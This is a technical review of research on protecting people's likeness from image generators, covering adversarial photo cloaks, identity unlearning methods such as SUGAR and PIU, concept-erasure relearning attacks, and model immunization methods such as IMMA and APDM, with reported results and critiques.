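- **Denoising term.** The software runs the noise predictor with and without the identity information and takes the difference, which isolates the effect of the reference photo. It then compares the angles within this difference in the same way.

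The researchers computed the cloaks on one surrogate model, IP-Adapter SDXL Plus Face, with a budget of 8 out of 255, and tested them on 300 faces. Their identity score averages the outputs of three face-recognition networks, so it isn't comparable with scores from other studies. The last column gives the results after applying UDAP, a recent purifier.

| Method | Generator | No cloak | Best of six other cloaks | RotGuard | RotGuard, purified |
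|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter SDXL Plus Face (surrogate) | U-Net | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| IP-Adapter | U-Net | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| InstantID | U-Net | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| MUSE | U-Net | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| MS-Diffusion | U-Net | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| DreamBooth | U-Net | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 IP-Adapter | Transformer | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
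| Personalize Anything | Transformer | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| InfiniteYou | Transformer | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

RotGuard reduces the score on every method, but not by enough to claim general protection. The reduction is 57% or more on the two IP-Adapter tools and InstantID, but only 21% to 31% on the transformers and 10% on DreamBooth. An attacker who switches to InfiniteYou gets a score of 0.50 from a cloaked photo, which is higher than MUSE or MS-Diffusion gets from an unprotected one. IDProtector does worse on most of the tools, lowering the score from 0.56 to 0.49 on IP-Adapter and from 0.60 to 0.53 on InstantID.

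The query term, which gives RotGuard its name, seems to contribute little. The encoder term alone lowered the score to 0.30 on IP-Adapter and 0.15 on InstantID. Adding the query term raised or lowered the scores on the three transformers by about 0.01 or less. Adding the denoising term then lowered them by 0.05 to 0.11, so it accounts for much of the protection on newer models.

UDAP removed about half of the protection on the two IP-Adapter tools and most of it on MUSE. The protection appears to hold up far better on InstantID, where scores stayed between 0.14 and 0.17 after compression, blur, added noise or purification. But Xiong and colleagues didn't process unprotected photos in the same way, so the processing itself may account for some of the remaining drop in scores. They also didn't test regenerating the photos with a large image model, which defeated PDM.

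### Editors that read the whole photo

PhotoGuard, from 2023, was one of the first cloaks against diffusion-based editing. Its simpler version attacks the autoencoder, changing the photo until its latent resembles that of a plain grey image, which leaves the editing model little of the original picture to work with. A stronger version traces the effect of each pixel through the whole generation process, which takes too much computation to be practical for today's larger models. FaceLock, a later defence, allows the edit but is designed to make the person in the result unrecognisable.

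Current large image models blur the line between editing a photo and copying a face. Models such as FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 divide the reference photo into patches and process them together with the caption and the unfinished picture (the canvas). They can move a person from one photo into an entirely new scene, and they don't need a separate face encoder to do it. At each attention layer, every canvas patch divides its attention between the three sources:

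a_text + a_canvas + a_reference = 1

Defenders disagree about whether to raise or lower these shares. Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, lower a_reference so that the model ignores the photo. They report that this cut face-recognition accuracy by over 70% in tests of FLUX.1 Kontext and Step1X-Edit on real faces from CelebA-HQ and VGGFace2.

In *Copying As Defense*, Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) increase attention to the reference photo instead of reducing it. They push a_reference, the share of attention the photo receives, towards 1 in the early layers, which makes the model reproduce the photo instead of editing it. Reducing that share would leave more attention for the caption and canvas, so the model could still carry out the request. Across two editors and several sets of photos, their method cut the share of successful edits from 81.4% to 24.0%, compared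 with 43.0% for DeContext.

This disagreement is partly about what counts as success. For someone worried about their likeness, an edited picture of a stranger is acceptable, and so is a copy of a photo that was already public. DeContext's serious weakness is that it can fail on full-body photos. In one example, the face covered only 49 of the 1,024 patches, so the optimizer could lower average attention mostly by reducing it in the background, and the requested edits still worked on the actual person.

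*VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) spreads the model's attention evenly over the reference photo so that the model can't pick out details. Human raters judged the results of 150 requests to place a subject in a new scene. The table shows how many edits succeeded, with each cloak's budget in brackets. EditShield, an older cloak, pushes the photo's encoding away from the original.

| Cloak | FLUX.2 | FIBO-Edit |
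|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 59% |
| PhotoGuard | 7% (12) | 41% (32) |
| EditShield | 6% (8) | 29% (32) |
| DeContext | 51% (32) | 35% (16) |
| VETO | 7% (4) | 17% (12) |

On FLUX.2, VETO achieves the same result as PhotoGuard with a much less visible change. The same cloaks also worked on four variants of FLUX.2, where an automated judge counted between 1% and 6% of edits as successful. This matters because many attackers use modified copies of a model.

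These figures don't measure likeness. The people in the test pictures were synthetic, and an edit with conspicuous flaws counted as a failure even if the person remained recognisable. Cropping or JPEG compression can also substantially weaken VETO at the budget of 4. A version built to resist such changes, with a budget of 8, still let edits succeed at 55% of the unprotected rate after compression and resizing. The purifier GrIDPure weakened that version even more.

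### Ordinary compression and unexpected models

Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, tested how well eight cloaks work after the processing that any uploaded photo might go through. They cloaked 100 CelebA-HQ portraits, compressed them as JPEGs, shrank them, or did both, and then edited or animated them. The table shows how closely each result matched the result from an unprotected photo, measured by SSIM, where 1 means identical. A higher score after processing means the cloak has weakened.

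| Cloak | Use | No processing | JPEG | JPEG and shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Forgery | Editing | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| DF-RAP | Editing | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| FaceShield | Editing | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| FaceLock | Editing | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| AdvDM | Animation | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Mist | Animation | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| PhotoGuard | Animation | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Silencer-I | Animation | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

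DF-RAP was designed to survive compression on social media, but it lost most of its effect when photos were compressed and then shrunk. FaceLock held up much better, so existing defences don't all struggle equally. FaceShield and Anti-Forgery had little effect on the edited pictures even before processing. The animation results are harder to judge because they aren't compared with results from unprotected photos that went through the same processing.

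Sun and colleagues also built a purifier that processes a photo in 1.3 seconds, using existing image-restoration models. After purification, faces in edits of FaceLock-protected photos had an identity similarity of 0.78 to those in edits of unprotected photos. For videos made from purified PhotoGuard-protected portraits, the similarity was 0.79.

The other test covered editing with a model the defender didn't expect. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) computed six cloaks, including PhotoGuard, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ran 2,100 edits of celebrity portraits, objects and animals. They compared each edit with the same edit of the unprotected picture using PSNR, which is higher when the pixels of two images are closer in value.

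Switching to Stable Diffusion 2.0 made little difference for the attacker. The six cloaks averaged 15.0 on the version they were designed for and 14.7 on 2.0. Redrawing the photo first with a purifier based on a FLUX model had a much larger effect, raising the averages to 18.6 and 18.3. Unprotected pictures that went through the same purifier scored 19.6 and 19.3, so little of the cloaks' effect remained.

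The defender can't avoid this just by using a newer surrogate. When Zhao and colleagues recomputed PhotoGuard on Step1X-Edit, a transformer, the FLUX-based purifier still raised the score from 20.1 to 22.6. This shows that editing works again, but the study doesn't report identity scores, so we can't tell how closely the faces match.

The evidence on current large models therefore depends on whether their weights are public. Researchers have tested cloaks on the reference-photo features of several open models, including FLUX.2, and the tests on FLUX.1 Kontext and Step1X-Edit used real faces. None of these studies measured whether a cloak keeps a real person's face out of pictures made by a closed commercial model. Zhao and colleagues uploaded cloaked pictures to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Pro and other services, and all of the services edited them successfully. But the published examples show a kitten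 and a cartoon, and the cloaks were made for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### What the encoder reads and what people recognise

A cloak against an identity encoder must make the encoder represent the face as someone else's, while friends looking at the photo still recognise the person. DLADiff shows that this is possible for a particular encoder, because that encoder reacts to fine patterns that people ignore.

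Purification exploits the same gap. It removes the fine patterns and keeps the features that people recognise. A defender could prevent this only by changing those features, but then the photo would start to look like someone else to the person's friends. Cloaks against fine-tuning face a similar limit, but they can do damage in more ways because errors can build up during training. An encoder processes the photo only once, and the attacker can see within moments whether the result looks right.

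Cloaks should become even less effective as encoders improve. Developers want face recognition to work on compressed, blurred and badly lit photos, and training a network for this may also make it less sensitive to cloaks. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) tested older cloaks against commercial face-recognition services, whose operators had kept updating their systems. Most cloaked photos again scored above the threshold for a match.

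A cloak that worked on every encoder would also interfere with useful services that rely on face recognition. For example, if someone gave a cloaked portrait to a service that searches the web for deepfakes of them, the service would search for the wrong face.

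## SUGAR and other methods for removing a known person

Unlike a cloak, identity unlearning changes the generator, so in principle one change covers every photo of a person, including old ones and ones taken without their knowledge.

### What the model has to forget

*Generative Unlearning for Any Identity* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to formally define the task of removing a known person from a generative model. Its method, GUIDE, works on EG3D, a GAN that can show a face from different angles. An encoder E finds the internal code w = E(x) for a photo x, and the generator G turns that code back into a face, G(w).

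This works even for people who appear nowhere in the training data. Removing a person therefore can't just mean deleting a stored record of them, because there may be none. It means that the changed generator, G′, no longer rebuilds their face when somebody supplies a photo. Three conditions have to hold:

- For the photo used in unlearning, G′(w) shows a different person from G(w).
- The same is true for other photos of that person, which played no part in the unlearning.
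- For everyone else, G′(w) stays close to G(w).

Without the condition on other photos, a method could pass by forgetting one picture, and a malicious user would simply supply another.

GUIDE needs a single photo of the person. An obvious plan is to redirect their code to the average face, whose code is w̄. But somebody who already looks fairly average would hardly change, so GUIDE continues past the average and out the other side:

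w_target = w̄ − d (w − w̄)/‖w − w̄‖

The difference w − w̄ represents what distinguishes the person from the average, and d sets how far past the average the target lies. Training then changes the generator so that it produces the target's face from the person's code. It also applies the same shift to nearby codes, which other photos of the person are likely to map to, and penalises changes to faces at randomly chosen codes.

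*LEGATO* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) later tested GUIDE on celebrity photos. Faces generated before and after GUIDE's change had an identity similarity of 0.02 for the photo used in unlearning and 0.23 for other photos of the same person. GUIDE's unlearning therefore extends to other photos of the person, though it is less complete for them. These scores use a different face-recognition network than the usual ISM, so they aren't directly comparable with the scores for cloaks.

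### How SUGAR removes many people

GUIDE was designed to remove one person. *SUGAR* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) found that using GUIDE to remove several people damages the model, because the faces of people who were meant to be kept also start to drift towards an average face.

SUGAR gives each removed person a stand-in face of their own. A small network T learns to turn the person's identity direction into a new one:

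w_target = w̄ − d · T(w − w̄)/‖T(w − w̄)‖

This is GUIDE's formula with T added. Training rewards T for keeping the generator's internal features close to the original ones, which makes the stand-in a plausible face. It also rewards T for making the finished picture look like somebody else to a face-recognition network.

The generator then learns to draw the stand-in at the person's code and at codes around it. The people most at risk of accidental damage are those whose codes lie near a removed person's. SUGAR therefore samples points around each removed code, estimates how much each weight matters to the faces there, and makes the important weights expensive to change:

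L = L_forget + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value before unlearning, and Fᵢ is its estimated importance. The penalty doesn't require a list of everyone whose likeness the model should keep.

The table shows identity similarity before and after unlearning. The scores should be low for removed people and high for others. The scores for others come from FFHQ, the set of faces that EG3D was trained on.

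| People removed | Removed people: GUIDE | Removed people: SUGAR | Others: GUIDE | Others: SUGAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 20 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 50 | −0.04 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

GUIDE has better forgetting scores than SUGAR, but mostly because it also forgets the people it was meant to keep. After it has removed 50 people, its images of the others no longer resemble them either. SUGAR still separates removed people from retained ones, although the gap between the two groups narrows from about 0.22 with one person removed to 0.12 with 50. Its penalty protects faces similar to each removed person's, which may also preserve some of that person's own features.

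Nguyen and colleagues claim an improvement in retention of up to 700%. That figure is an average that depends heavily on the 50-person test, where GUIDE's score is so close to zero that SUGAR's is about 30 times as large. Without that test, the average improvement on the same faces is about 160%.

Sixty people also tried to match photos to generated faces. When the person had been removed, 80% to 100% of participants failed to find the match, whether the method was SUGAR or GUIDE. For people who had not been removed, participants identified 86% of SUGAR's faces but only 1.9% of GUIDE's. This is good evidence that a similarity of around 0.3 can be low enough to hide someone from a casual viewer, though a friend might still notice a resemblance.

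Deletion requests arrive one after another, so Nguyen and colleagues also removed people in four successive batches, each starting from the model the previous batch produced. In their example pictures, GUIDE's damage builds up with each batch, while the faces retained by SUGAR keep their appearance. They report removing up to 200 people in total.

Using a separate stand-in for each removed person also helps hide who asked for removal. If the model turned them all into much the same face, anyone could feed it photos and see who had been removed. GUIDE's replacement faces form a distinct cluster in the generator's internal features, while SUGAR's mix with ordinary faces.

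### LEGATO's removable adapters

LEGATO leaves EG3D's original weights alone and adds small trainable modules after each stage of the generator. Each module is a neural ODE, a network that moves the generator's internal features along a smooth path in small steps:

h(t+1) = h(t) + Δt · f(h(t), t, θ)

The network f sets the direction at each point, and the step size Δt affects how strongly the model forgets. Chen and colleagues trained 1.5 million parameters this way, compared with 28.2 million for GUIDE. Similarity on other photos of the removed person was 0.18, compared with 0.23 for GUIDE, and other people's faces changed less. The advantage was larger after removing three people, when similarity was 0.20, compared with 0.47 for GUIDE.

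The smooth path seems to help only a little. An ordinary adapter of the same size removed the person's likeness slightly more thoroughly, with a similarity of 0.16, but altered other faces more than LEGATO did.

Chen and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that the paths of two different people never meet, so removing one person shouldn't interfere with another. The same property suggests a weakness, because if two faces never merge, the information that distinguishes them is still there, and such a path can in principle be reversed. Publishing a model protected this way is also a problem for a simpler reason, which is that the original weights are still in it and the protection sits in separate modules. LEGATO therefore suits a provider that keeps the whole model on its own servers.

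### PIU and generators that take identity vectors

The methods so far apply to a GAN, while most current misuse involves diffusion models. Arc2Face is a diffusion model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that takes an ArcFace identity vector in place of a word in a fixed caption. Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, retrain it so that the removed person's vector produces somebody else, whom they call the anchor. The training target for the predicted noise is

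ε̂_target = ε̂(anchor) − η [ε̂(person) − ε̂(anchor)]

Both predictions on the right come from the original model. With η = 0, the changed model copies the anchor. A larger η also pushes it away from whatever distinguishes the person from the anchor. In a test on ten people, the identity score was 0.56 with η = 0 and 0.34 with η = 1. At η = 3 it fell to 0.19, but the pictures were worse.

A second loss keeps the model's predictions for other people unchanged. PIU also trains on random blends of the person's vectors to cover more than the available photos. It changes only 4.29% of the weights, in the attention layers that respond most strongly to identity.

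In separate tests on 50 people, PIU lowered the removed person's average score from 0.78 to 0.31, while other people's scores fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. An earlier method, WID, removed the person just as well but lowered other people's scores to 0.44.

The choice of anchor affects whether the removed person can still be recognised. *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* (2026) describes an adapter that redirects identity vectors before they reach Arc2Face. When the adapter redirected a person to the most similar available face, a face recogniser still matched the result to the original person. A less similar target avoided this. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues also got stronger forgetting from less similar anchors, but picture quality fell somewhat, so they chose a moderate distance as a compromise.

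### IREU and the encoder

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *IREU*, change only the image encoder of a zero-shot portrait tool, so that it misreads the removed person.

To find out which parts of the encoder's output describe identity, they use face-swapping software to put another face into the same photo. They compare the encoder's outputs for the original and swapped photos, z and z_swap, and keep the 40% of the numbers that differ most. The encoder then learns to produce a shifted output for the person:

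z̃ = z + α M ⊙ (z − z_swap)

M is a mask that selects those numbers, ⊙ applies the mask to each number separately, and α sets the size of the shift. Training keeps the output for everyone else unchanged. Shifting all the numbers, not just the selected ones, ruined the pictures of other people.

The tests used FastComposer, a tool built on Stable Diffusion 1.5. After IREU removed a person, generated pictures of them had a similarity of 0.01 to the photo used in unlearning and 0.15 to other photos of them. Pictures of other people kept a similarity of 0.55. When IREU removed five people at once, the similarity to photos not used in unlearning was still 0.15.

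The altered encoder also worked in another tool, PhotoMaker, without further training. Shi and colleagues present this as an advantage because a provider could update several products at once. But if an altered encoder fits into a tool without adjustment, the original will too. FastComposer's encoder comes from CLIP, whose original weights anyone can download, so users who run the model on their own computers can undo IREU by putting the original encoder back.

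### Erasing a celebrity's name

Ordinary text-to-image models have no identity vector to redirect, so researchers usually try to break the connection between a celebrity's name and face. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) uses a target much like PIU's, with an empty caption in place of the anchor, so the name no longer leads the model to draw the person. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates the change directly, without training, and edits the cross-attention layers so that the name has the same effect as a general phrase such as "a person". MACE combines a similar edit with fine-tuning.

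Removing one celebrity from a model can change how it draws others, because their faces share much of the same structure. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), removing Bruce Lee with an older method altered pictures of Tom Cruise about twice as much as those of Anne Hathaway. CARE, the study's new method, more than halved the change for Cruise.

Blocking a person's name also protects them much less than removing their face from what the model knows, because the name is only one way to reach that knowledge. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve erasure methods without using captions. Starting from a picture of the erased subject, they searched for random noise that the erased model would turn back into that picture. The search worked even against methods that resist cleverly worded captions. They conclude that current erasure methods often cut the link between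 word and image but leave the visual knowledge in place.

This kind of evidence needs careful interpretation, because a flexible enough search can make almost any model reproduce a picture. Xiang and colleagues found that even a model with random weights could do it, and they added a constraint to rule out such false positives. For faces, a stricter comparison would be a model trained to draw people but never trained on this person. Seo and colleagues show that a good face generator can reconstruct faces that were not in its training data, so a successful reconstruction may reflect general skill with faces as well as memory of the celebrity. In either case, the model can still produce the likeness of someone who wants to be removed.

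### Does the person come back after fine-tuning?

The closest test comes from Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*. They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on pictures that included only other celebrities. They were not trying to bring the erased people back. The table shows how often a celebrity-recognition network identified the erased people when the researchers prompted the model with their names.

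| Erasure method | After erasure | After fine-tuning on other celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| MACE | 4% | 39% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 69% |
| SHS | 8% | 89% |
| SalUn | 36% | 94% |
| ESD | 14% | 95% |
| SDD | 56% | 97% |

Fine-tuning undid much of the effect of six of the seven methods, and almost all of ESD's. EraseDiff's results show why testing only after erasure can be misleading. The right celebrity appeared in 0% of its pictures at first, but in more than two thirds after fine-tuning.

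Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified, linear diffusion model. Suppose erasure has set the model's response to zero along certain directions, which represent the erased person. Fine-tuning on new pictures pushes the weights back along those directions with a strength of at least

2 σₜ √γ

where σₜ is the weight of the noise at timestep t, and γ measures the smallest overlap between the directions in the new training and the erased ones. Only zero overlap would make this minimum disappear. Real models aren't linear, so this is an illustration and not a proof about Stable Diffusion. But it fits the experiment well, since portraits of other celebrities have a lot in common with portraits of the erased ones.

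UCE's resistance applies only to the old name. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that it holds because the edit ties the name directly to a more general idea, in layers that later training on other people barely changes. An attacker with photos can attach the face to a new word instead. UCE also does worse when someone trains the model specifically to recover what was erased. In *Erased or Dormant?* (2025), light fine-tuning of this kind brought back convincing pictures of objects that UCE and ESD had erased.

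Attackers can also recover erased people from newer models. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) reports that after a fine-tuning attack on versions of Flux with celebrities erased, a recognition network identified those celebrities in 79% of cases.

The newest studies, both from November 2026, use objects and styles instead of people. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned it on four photos of a dog, which is close to an ordinary DreamBooth user's situation. With ESD, the rate at which guns appeared rose from 2% to 24%. Their method, SHACE, kept it to 6%. SHACE first identifies attention heads (small parallel units within the attention layers) that fine-tuning tends not to change, then freezes them during the erasure. Without this step, the rate rose from 0% to 34%. Choosing the right heads seems to matter less than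 freezing some of them, because freezing 30 at random gave 4%. The careful choice helped mainly against captions designed to get around the erasure.

The training photos in that experiment were unrelated to guns. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE, like other methods that edit a model's weights, offers no general guarantee when someone trains the model directly on the erased subject, as a person with photos of their target would.

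*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tested whether a short LoRA training run on 2,000 generated pictures could restore Van Gogh's style after erasure. The study's own method, CeFlune, suppressed the style in 99% of test pictures before the run and in none afterwards. Four other methods suppressed it in between 1.5% and 18.5% of pictures after the run. AdvUnlearn, which trains against hostile captions during erasure, fell only from 92% to 72.5%. Resistance to relearning therefore varies widely between methods, but results from 2,000 pictures of a painting style are a poor guide to whether a model could relearn a face from four photos.

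These relearning tests all use celebrities, objects or styles that the model had already learned well, not private individuals. The main experiments on GUIDE, SUGAR, LEGATO, PIU and IREU include less familiar faces, but they don't fine-tune the model after removing the person.

### What the attacker's photos put back

Even without that experiment, there is strong reason to expect that a private person's likeness can be restored after unlearning. Perfect unlearning would leave the model as if it had never seen the person. DreamBooth starts from the same position whenever somebody uses it to teach a model an unknown face, so an attacker needs only a few photos to teach the model the person's face again.

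Better unlearning can't change this, because the task requires the model to keep its ability to draw other people, and that ability also helps it learn one more face.

PIU and IREU do somewhat better than this against a user who runs the tool without modifying it. Besides deleting knowledge, they misdirect the person's photos, so supplying a new photo doesn't help by itself. But fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the output matches the photos, which works directly against the misdirection, and nobody has shown that either method survives it. Lasting resistance would need training designed for it, as in the immunization methods IMMA and APDM. Older public models would also remain available.

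A developer also could not remove everybody in advance. Each person has to come forward and supply at least one photo. SUGAR's retention score had already fallen to 0.36 after 50 removals, and the developer of a popular open model would have to remove many millions of people.

### Deletion requests and hosted services

Unlearning is more useful when the provider keeps control of the model. Users of a hosted portrait service can't swap the encoder, detach an adapter or go back to an earlier version. If the service doesn't allow fine-tuning, they can't retrain it on the face either. A person who finds that the service makes convincing pictures of them could ask to be removed, and PIU and IREU suggest that the removal would also work for photos the provider has never seen.

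Shi and colleagues also point to the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which lets people request the erasure of their personal data. Retraining a large model from scratch after every request would be impractical, so an approximate method may be the only feasible option. How well it satisfies the request depends on what it removes. Blocking a celebrity's name prevents the easiest misuse, but if the model's weights still encode the face, the provider has only hidden the data.

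Open models usually benefit less. If a celebrity's name no longer works in a prompt, someone who wants pictures of that person has to find photos and train the model on them, or download someone else's LoRA, which may put off a casual user. Suriyakumar and colleagues still consider unlearning valuable for developers, but they ask who is responsible when a customer fine-tunes a cleaned model and unknowingly restores the erased material.

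Hosted services also face a version of this problem, because providers keep training their models. Training on new portraits could restore a model's ability to depict people the provider had already removed, so the provider would have to test for every one of them again before each release.

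## IMMA and APDM, which train the weights to resist a subject

A model can relearn a subject after unlearning it. Immunization is meant to prevent this by publishing weights that give bad results when someone fine-tunes them on a chosen subject. Because the protection is in the model, it should hold even if the attacker has only clean photos.

### IMMA's search for a bad starting point

Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, applied this idea to text-to-image models. They borrowed from meta-learning, a family of methods that can find starting weights from which a network learns new tasks quickly. IMMA looks for starting weights from which the network learns one particular subject badly:

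max_θ L(x_D, c; θ, φ*), where φ* = argmin_φ L(x_A, c; θ, φ)

Here θ is the weights the developer will publish, and φ is whatever the attacker trains, such as a LoRA or the network itself. L is the loss of the attacker's training method, and c is the caption. The simulated attacker uses x_A and the defender uses x_D, which are separate pictures of the same subject. The attacker picks φ to minimize the loss, and the defender picks θ so that even this minimum stays high. Anti-DreamBooth has a similar two-level problem, but its defender changes pixels instead of weights.

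An exact solution would need a complete fine-tuning run after every small change to θ. IMMA simulates only one step of the attack in each round:

1. Draw one batch of the subject's pictures for the simulated attacker and another for the defender.
2. Take one fine-tuning step on the attacker's batch, continuing from where the simulated attacker stopped in the previous round.
3. If the attacker's method changes the model's own weights, copy the new values into the model.
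4. Adjust the cross-attention weights, which connect the caption to the picture, to raise the loss on the defender's batch.

The simulated attacker continues from the previous round, so its single steps add up to a longer attack. When Zheng and Yeh restarted it each round, or left out the copying, the model could still learn the subject. When they left out the simulated attacker and only raised the loss, the model produced poor pictures after fine-tuning on an unrelated subject.

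The clearest results come from tests on ten everyday objects, such as a parachute and a church. Zheng and Yeh took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with one object removed by the erasure method ESD, and tried to restore that object by training a LoRA on 20 pictures of it. After three passes through the pictures, a classifier recognised the object in 45.5% of generated images without IMMA and 2.2% with it. But IMMA, whose formula has no term for preserving the model's other abilities, also lowered the recognition rate for the other nine objects from 70.6% to 49.3%.

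IMMA did less well against personalization. Zheng and Yeh tested it on ten subjects, including a chair, a purse and a castle, with four to six photos of each. On average, it reduced DINO similarity by 37% for Textual Inversion, 28% for DreamBooth with LoRA, and only 12% for full DreamBooth. A 12% cut to the 0.67 that Ruiz and colleagues measured for DreamBooth would leave 0.59. The simulated and real attackers used different rare words, which makes the test more realistic.

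For faces, Zheng and Yeh show only example pictures of celebrities, made using DreamBooth with LoRA. In these examples, the protected model no longer produces the person, but the paper reports no scores for faces.

### MIMA and GIFT

A developer would need to protect more than one subject. *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (Zheng and Yeh, 2024) extends IMMA to two or three subjects at once. Its method, MIMA, makes a copy of the model for each subject and takes one training step on each copy. It then merges the copies into a single model and works out how to change the original weights so that the merged model has a high loss on every subject.

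For the cross-attention layers that process the caption, the merge solves a small optimization problem:

minimize ‖C_reg W − C_reg W₀‖², subject to C W = O

W₀ is the original table of weights and W is the merged one. C holds the encoded captions of the protected subjects, and O holds each copy's outputs for its own subject. C_reg holds encoded captions for ordinary content. The merged layer has to reproduce what each copy learned about its subject while changing its outputs for everything else as little as possible. MIMA averages the remaining weights.

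The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased objects after LoRA training, and how often it recognised other objects before and after immunization. For comparison, Zheng and Yeh trained a version of IMMA on all three objects together. Only the two rows for three objects are directly comparable, because the single-object test used a different erasure method.

| Method | Erased objects, no immunization | Erased objects, immunized | Other objects, before | Other objects, after |
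|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA, one object | 45.5% | 2.2% | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| IMMA, three objects | 39.0% | 15.6% | 81.7% | 83.9% |
| MIMA, three objects | 39.0% | 1.4% | 81.7% | 77.1% |

MIMA blocked the relearning of three objects with only a small loss elsewhere. Its effect on personalization was again weaker. Averaged over four training methods, it reduced DINO similarity by 14% to 29% across ten groups of two or three subjects. The subjects included pets, furniture and scenes, but no people. Zheng and Yeh took these measurements after only 40 steps of fine-tuning.

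Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, set out to reduce the damage that IMMA does to other content. GIFT doesn't simulate an attacker. It alternates between ordinary training on pictures the model should still be able to draw and an immunizing step on the protected subject, with the loss

L = −L_subject + β Σⱼ MSE(zⱼ, nⱼ)

The first term raises the noise-prediction error on the subject. In the second, zⱼ is the output of the network's layer j for a picture of the subject, nⱼ is random noise with the same mean and variance, and MSE is the mean squared difference between them. This term pushes the layer's output towards noise because a network that fails to draw a subject can still hold information about it in its inner layers, which later fine-tuning could use.

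The order of the steps also matters, because alternating them instead of adding the losses together corrects the combined update for how the ordinary training step has just changed the model. Abdalla and colleagues credit this correction with much of the improvement in how well the model keeps other content.

In tests on 26 objects, GIFT resisted DreamBooth somewhat less than IMMA did, but the protected model learned unrelated objects almost as well as an unprotected one. Protection can wear off in longer attacks. When Abdalla and colleagues trained a protected model on Van Gogh pictures, it produced only noise until about step 600. After that, its pictures increasingly resembled the training images, though they didn't match the caption's request for a cat in Van Gogh's style. With a face, near-copies of the photos would give the attacker little new material, but they would mean that the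 model had started to learn the person.

After Abdalla and colleagues immunized a model against explicit content, 1,000 steps of training on an innocuous caption made it more resistant. They leave the reason for future work. In the work on unlearning, by contrast, harmless fine-tuning often brought erased celebrities back.

GIFT protects one subject at a time, and Abdalla and colleagues did not test it on named people. They warn that it may damage permitted content that resembles the protected content. This makes faces difficult, because the model has to resist learning one face while still learning others with nearly the same structure.

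### Why APDM doesn't simply raise the loss

APDM (Anti-Personalized Diffusion Models), from Lee and colleagues, takes on this case more directly. It uses a few photos of a person to change Stable Diffusion so that later personalization on that person fails. The obvious way to do this is to raise the loss on the person's photos while keeping it low on generic pictures of people:

L_adv = −L_person + λ L_class

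L_class is DreamBooth's prior-preservation loss and λ is its weight. Lee and colleagues argue that these two goals conflict. Training can settle only where the gradient of the total is zero, which means that

∇L_person = λ ∇L_class

Both gradients then point in the same direction, so a small change to the weights that raises the loss on the person also raises it on everyone else. With λ = 1, improving both goals at such a point would require each gradient to be longer than the other, which is impossible.

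This proof shows less than they suggest. Any sum of two competing losses, including APDM's own, settles where a small change can't improve both, and that point may still be a good compromise. A more convincing reason is that the error on the person's photos can grow without limit, while the loss on generic pictures is already too low to fall much further. Training can therefore keep reducing the total by making the model worse on the person, even if it also gets somewhat worse at everything else.

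Their experiment supports the practical conclusion. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on this loss for 800 rounds and tracked FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. FID rose for every value of λ they tried, though values of 10 and 15 slowed the damage at first.

### Comparing the person with a generic picture

APDM replaces the first term with a loss on pairs of pictures. It matches each photo of the person with a picture of a generic person, which the original model generates. For each picture, the software measures how far the model's error has moved from the original model's error:

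r = ‖ε̂_new − ε‖² − ‖ε̂_original − ε‖²

Calling this quantity r⁻ for the person's photo and r⁺ for the generic picture, the paired loss is

L_pair = −log σ(β(r⁻ − r⁺))

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the error on the person's photo rises relative to the error on the generic picture. Lee and colleagues adapted it from Direct Preference Optimization, a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers.

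Unlike the raw error, this loss levels off. With β = 1, widening the gap r⁻ − r⁺ from 0 to 2 cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.13, but widening it from 2 to 4 cuts it by only another 0.11. Once the model clearly favours the generic picture, making it even worse at the person barely lowers the loss. A larger β makes the loss level off sooner, after a smaller change to the model. Protection was much weaker with β = 10, where pictures of the person had a DINO similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.14 for β = 1. Pairing each photo with its own generic picture also helped, as the similarity was 0.28 without pairing.

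The full objective adds L_class to the paired loss, so the model also keeps practising ordinary pictures of people.

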